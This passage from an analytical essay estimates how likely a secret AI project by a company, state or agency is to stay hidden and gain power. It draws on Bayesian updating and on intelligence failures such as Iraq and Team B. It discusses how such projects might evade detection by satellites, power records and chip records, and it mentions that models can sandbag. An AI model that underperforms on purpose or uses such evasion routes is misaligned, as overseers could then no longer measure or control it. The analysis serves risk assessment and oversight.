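In the row for all five conditions, the low end of each range is the product of the lowest figures in that column, and the high end is the product of the highest. Both ends are extreme, since someone would have to be wrong in the same direction five times to reach either. Multiplying the midpoints is more useful, and it treats uncertainty correctly as long as the errors are unrelated. Someone who thinks the chance of the last step is either 0.1 percent or 10 percent, with no idea which, should use about 5 percent. That average depends almost entirely on the higher figure, so checking whether 10 percent is too high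 matters more than checking whether 0.1 percent is too low.

For the company and the agency, the last condition affects the result most. With everything else at its midpoint, raising that condition from its lowest to its highest value raises the company's result from 0.01 to 1 percent. Changing the chance that nobody else gets the capability moves the result only between 0.2 and 0.9 percent, and better leak rates would hardly change it. For the state, the leak rate matters most, because 5,000 people are either fairly safe or almost certain to be exposed, depending on which of Grimes's rates applies.

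Intelligence agencies teach their analysts to break judgements into parts in roughly this way. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* collects methods for working with incomplete and ambiguous information, such as listing the assumptions a conclusion depends on. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) is a companion to it. But RAND found that the agencies had made little effort to check whether such methods improve their analysis. A table like this one is probably more useful for showing where two people disagree than for making either person's judgement more accurate.

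*Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter from a handbook for intelligence analysts, explains that a scenario seems more likely the easier it is to imagine. A chief executive with a secret model is very easy to imagine. Each added detail makes the story more vivid but less probable, because one more thing has to be true.

### What a quiet year proves

Suppose that a hidden project, if there is one, would become visible at a rate of h per year. The chance that it stays invisible for t years is exp(−ht). If somebody gave the project a probability of p beforehand, then after t quiet years the probability is

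p·exp(−ht) / (p·exp(−ht) + 1 − p)

The next table starts from a 5 percent probability that the project exists.

| Quiet years | h = 0.7 | h = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 3.1% |

At the higher rate, one quiet year cuts the probability in half. At the lower rate, that takes about 14 years.

The rate h is the sum of the rates from separate sources of exposure. A dozen people at the Axios rate add about 0.03 a year, and accidents might bring the company's total to 0.05. The state's 5,000 people add 1.2 a year at the FBI rate but only 0.02 at Grimes's lowest rate, before counting construction sites and purchases. A year without exposure is therefore good evidence against a large project whose staff tend to leak, but almost no evidence against a small, loyal group.

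A leak counts towards h only if somebody recognises it. Heuer argues in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* that people tend to fit a surprising report into what they already believe, so leaks are usually less dangerous to a deceiver than expected. If observers dismiss nine leaks out of ten, the state's 1.2 falls to 0.12.

Signatures can also fade over time. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 MW and report that the computation chips perform per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a new site with the same computing power would draw about 32 MW after three years and less than 10 MW after five and a half, roughly the level below which satellite searches may fail. An aircraft carrier's reactors can produce more than 10 MW, so a state could also generate the power out of sight.

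AI may raise or lower h. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, predicts that AI will make technical spying cheap but also flood analysts with disinformation and noise. It concludes that human sources will become more important. Detection rates from past decades may therefore be a poor guide, especially for a project involving few people.

Someone who is unsure about h should also revise their estimate of it as quiet years pass. Suppose that 0.7 and 0.05 initially seem equally likely. After five quiet years, the probability of a project has fallen from 5 percent to about 2 percent. If there is a project, there is a 96 percent chance that it is the hard-to-see kind, so further silence will be only weak evidence that there is none. Taroni (2019), writing about forensic science, recalls the story in which Sherlock Holmes infers from a dog's silence that the night's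 visitor was someone the dog knew, rather than that nobody had come.

According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), standards for nuclear safeguards aim for about a 90 percent chance of detecting a significant diversion of material. At that rate, a clean inspection would reduce a 5 percent suspicion of diversion to about 0.5 percent. This does not imply that inspectors would miss about 10 percent of undeclared enrichment, as the paper concludes, because noticing that material is missing from a known plant is a different task from finding an undeclared plant. The 90 percent is also a target, not a measured success rate, and inspectors have no equivalent for AI.

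According to *Objective Evidence and Absence* (Strevens 2008), Elliott Sober thinks the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" cannot be literally true, and should mean only that absence of evidence is usually weak evidence of absence. Strevens suggests that absence of evidence is usually not objective evidence, because its strength depends on likelihoods that nothing objective settles. Both points apply here, since a quiet year always lowers the probability a little, but reasonable people can disagree about how much because they disagree about h.

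### Taking silence as proof

The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential commission's report, describes two opposite mistakes that American intelligence made within twelve years in interpreting an absence of evidence about Iraq. In November 1990, analysts had not detected a coordinated nuclear weapons programme, and they concluded that Iraq would probably not have a bomb until the late 1990s. After the 1991 war, they discovered a broad programme that had been much closer to success than they had thought. They had reasoned as if h were high, when Iraq was very good at hiding its programme.

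By 2002 analysts had overcorrected. They wanted proof that Iraq did not have banned weapons, and some treated evidence against their view as a sign of better concealment. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no stockpiles and no attempt since 1991 to restart the nuclear programme. Only a handful of Saddam Hussein's advisers had known about some of his decisions to stop the work and destroy the weapons, so even a well-placed spy might not have learned of them.

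In 2012 the National Security Archive (2012) obtained the CIA's own 2006 review of this failure. According to passages that Time highlighted, Iraq had secretly destroyed undeclared items and the evidence of them, and its later steps towards openness were clumsy but genuine. Analysts who expected deception took this openness as confirmation that Iraq was hiding something.

In an earlier case, in 1976, the CIA let a group of outside critics, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet forces. The group noted in its report, now in the CIA's online archive, that the Soviet Union had spent heavily on ways to find American missile submarines without listening for them. Team B found the "absence of a deployed system by this time" hard to understand and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one, though a simpler explanation was that the research had not worked.

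Team B's reasoning was weak, but its conclusion was not absurd. Hackaday's *Hide Silent, Hide Deep* (2020) reports that the Soviets worked on several such methods and claimed some success in tracking their own nuclear submarines. Team B also fairly criticized the official estimate for giving the Soviets little chance of success over the next ten years when American agencies knew little about the research. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still credits the group with exposing the CIA's habit of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like American ones.

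Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, made a more harmful version of the mistake in February 1942. He argued that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was ominous because it meant they were waiting for the right moment. According to an essay on the website Read the Sequences, saboteurs might wait, but people with no plans for sabotage are even more likely to commit none. The lack of sabotage should have made Warren less suspicious if an act of sabotage would have made him more suspicious.

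A numerical example illustrates the same rule. If p is 5 percent and h is 0.7, there is about a 2.5 percent chance that a project exists and becomes visible this year, which would raise the probability that one exists to 100 percent. Otherwise, that probability falls to 2.5 percent. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is 5 percent, the same as the starting probability. Someone who expects to be more worried whatever happens has therefore made a mistake.

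Silence can raise suspicion when people with nothing to hide would be expected to keep publishing, as Flerov saw when American physicists stopped publishing on fission. An AI company that suddenly stopped reporting a test it had always reported would deserve similar suspicion.

### Other errors

Treating linked conditions as independent can distort the result in either direction. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI can already do nearly all of a company's research. Each of the first three conditions has a 90 percent chance of holding if it can, and a 30 percent chance if it cannot. The average chance for each condition is 42 percent, and multiplying the three averages gives 7 percent. The correct answer is 17 percent, because the conditions tend to hold or fail together. If knowing that one condition holds would change the estimate for another, averages from unrelated sources should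 not be multiplied.

Detection methods can also fail together. Koopmanschap and Barten note that combining independent methods makes detection more likely. Three independent methods that each catch half of all hidden projects would together catch 88 percent. But a project inside an ordinary commercial data centre might get past satellites, electricity records and chip records for the same reason, and the combined figure would then be much closer to 50 percent.

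Separate reports can also depend on the same source. The WMD Commission found that nearly all the intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who made it up. Daily reports to the president could look like fresh confirmation when they repeated the same source. Articles in NDTV Profit, Exame and IBTimes UK about the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI largely repeated Mills's report for Axios, so an analyst should count them as one report.

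The commission also criticises "layering" in its conclusions, which OnTheIssues reproduces. Layering means building one judgement on another without carrying the uncertainty forward. An analyst may record each probable step as a fact and then call the whole story likely. The error shows when words such as "probably" appear early in an argument and disappear from its conclusion.

Every precedent in the argument is a scandal, so it makes the error of calibrating only on exposed secrets. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on AI systems as insider threats, says organisations tend to underestimate how many insiders are working against them, because the best ones may never be found. If correcting for secrets that never came out cut the FBI leak rate to a tenth, the state's lowest chance of keeping 5,000 people quiet would rise from 3 percent to 69 percent. But nobody knows how large the correction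 should be, and an analyst who assumes that thousands of secrets remain hidden is also guessing.

People often confuse a secret capability with secret power. The agency has the best chance of meeting the first four conditions, up to 77 percent, but its chance of dominating anyone is below 1 percent. Crypto AG's owners read other governments' messages for decades without being able to tell those governments what to do. An argument probably contains this error if it describes in detail how the holder built and hid the capability but covers the takeover in one sentence.

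A claim becomes unfalsifiable when every possible observation supports it. Iraq had bought high-strength aluminium tubes, which most American agencies thought were for enriching uranium. The tubes matched the size and material of rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, and Iraq said they were for rockets. Analysts called this a cover story. The commission concluded that the analysts had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved".

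AI companies could easily face the same treatment. Observers may take strong results as proof that a company has something even stronger in reserve, and weak results as proof that its model is underperforming on purpose. Each suspicion is sometimes correct, since developers do hold back models and models can sandbag. But someone who cannot name any result that would lower their estimate is no longer estimating a probability. Assessors can avoid this trap by writing down in advance which result would lower the estimate, and by how much.

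### What would change each estimate

For the company, an analyst should look for a contract that makes it the only supplier of AI systems to a ministry or army, without independent auditors who can examine the training data. Such a contract would greatly weaken the institutions that could stop the company's leaders. If it raised the probability of the last condition to between 10 and 50 percent, the result calculated from the midpoints would rise from 0.5 percent to about 3 percent. Another impressive mathematical proof would change the result much less, because it would concern an earlier condition that is already likely to hold.

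In the state's case, the most useful number would be how many people know the project's purpose. A legislator can sometimes ask how many people have clearance for a programme even when its details are off limits. If the number were 50 instead of 5,000, they would have a 96 percent chance of keeping quiet for three years even at Grimes's FBI rate, and the result would double to about 0.2 percent. If the 5,000 were mostly recent recruits from AI companies who talked as readily as the Axios sources, the result would fall almost to zero. The analyst would learn less from finding another data centre, since that would not show what the building was for.

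For the agency, it would be a technical study showing that the equipment leaks data and also accepts hidden commands. Commands that switch off a government's power stations or air defences could decide a war, whereas reading its messages helps in a negotiation. Giving the agency the same range as the state for the last condition would raise its result about tenfold, to 1.3 percent. Independent engineers can look for such commands without an insider's help if the buyers let them take the equipment apart.
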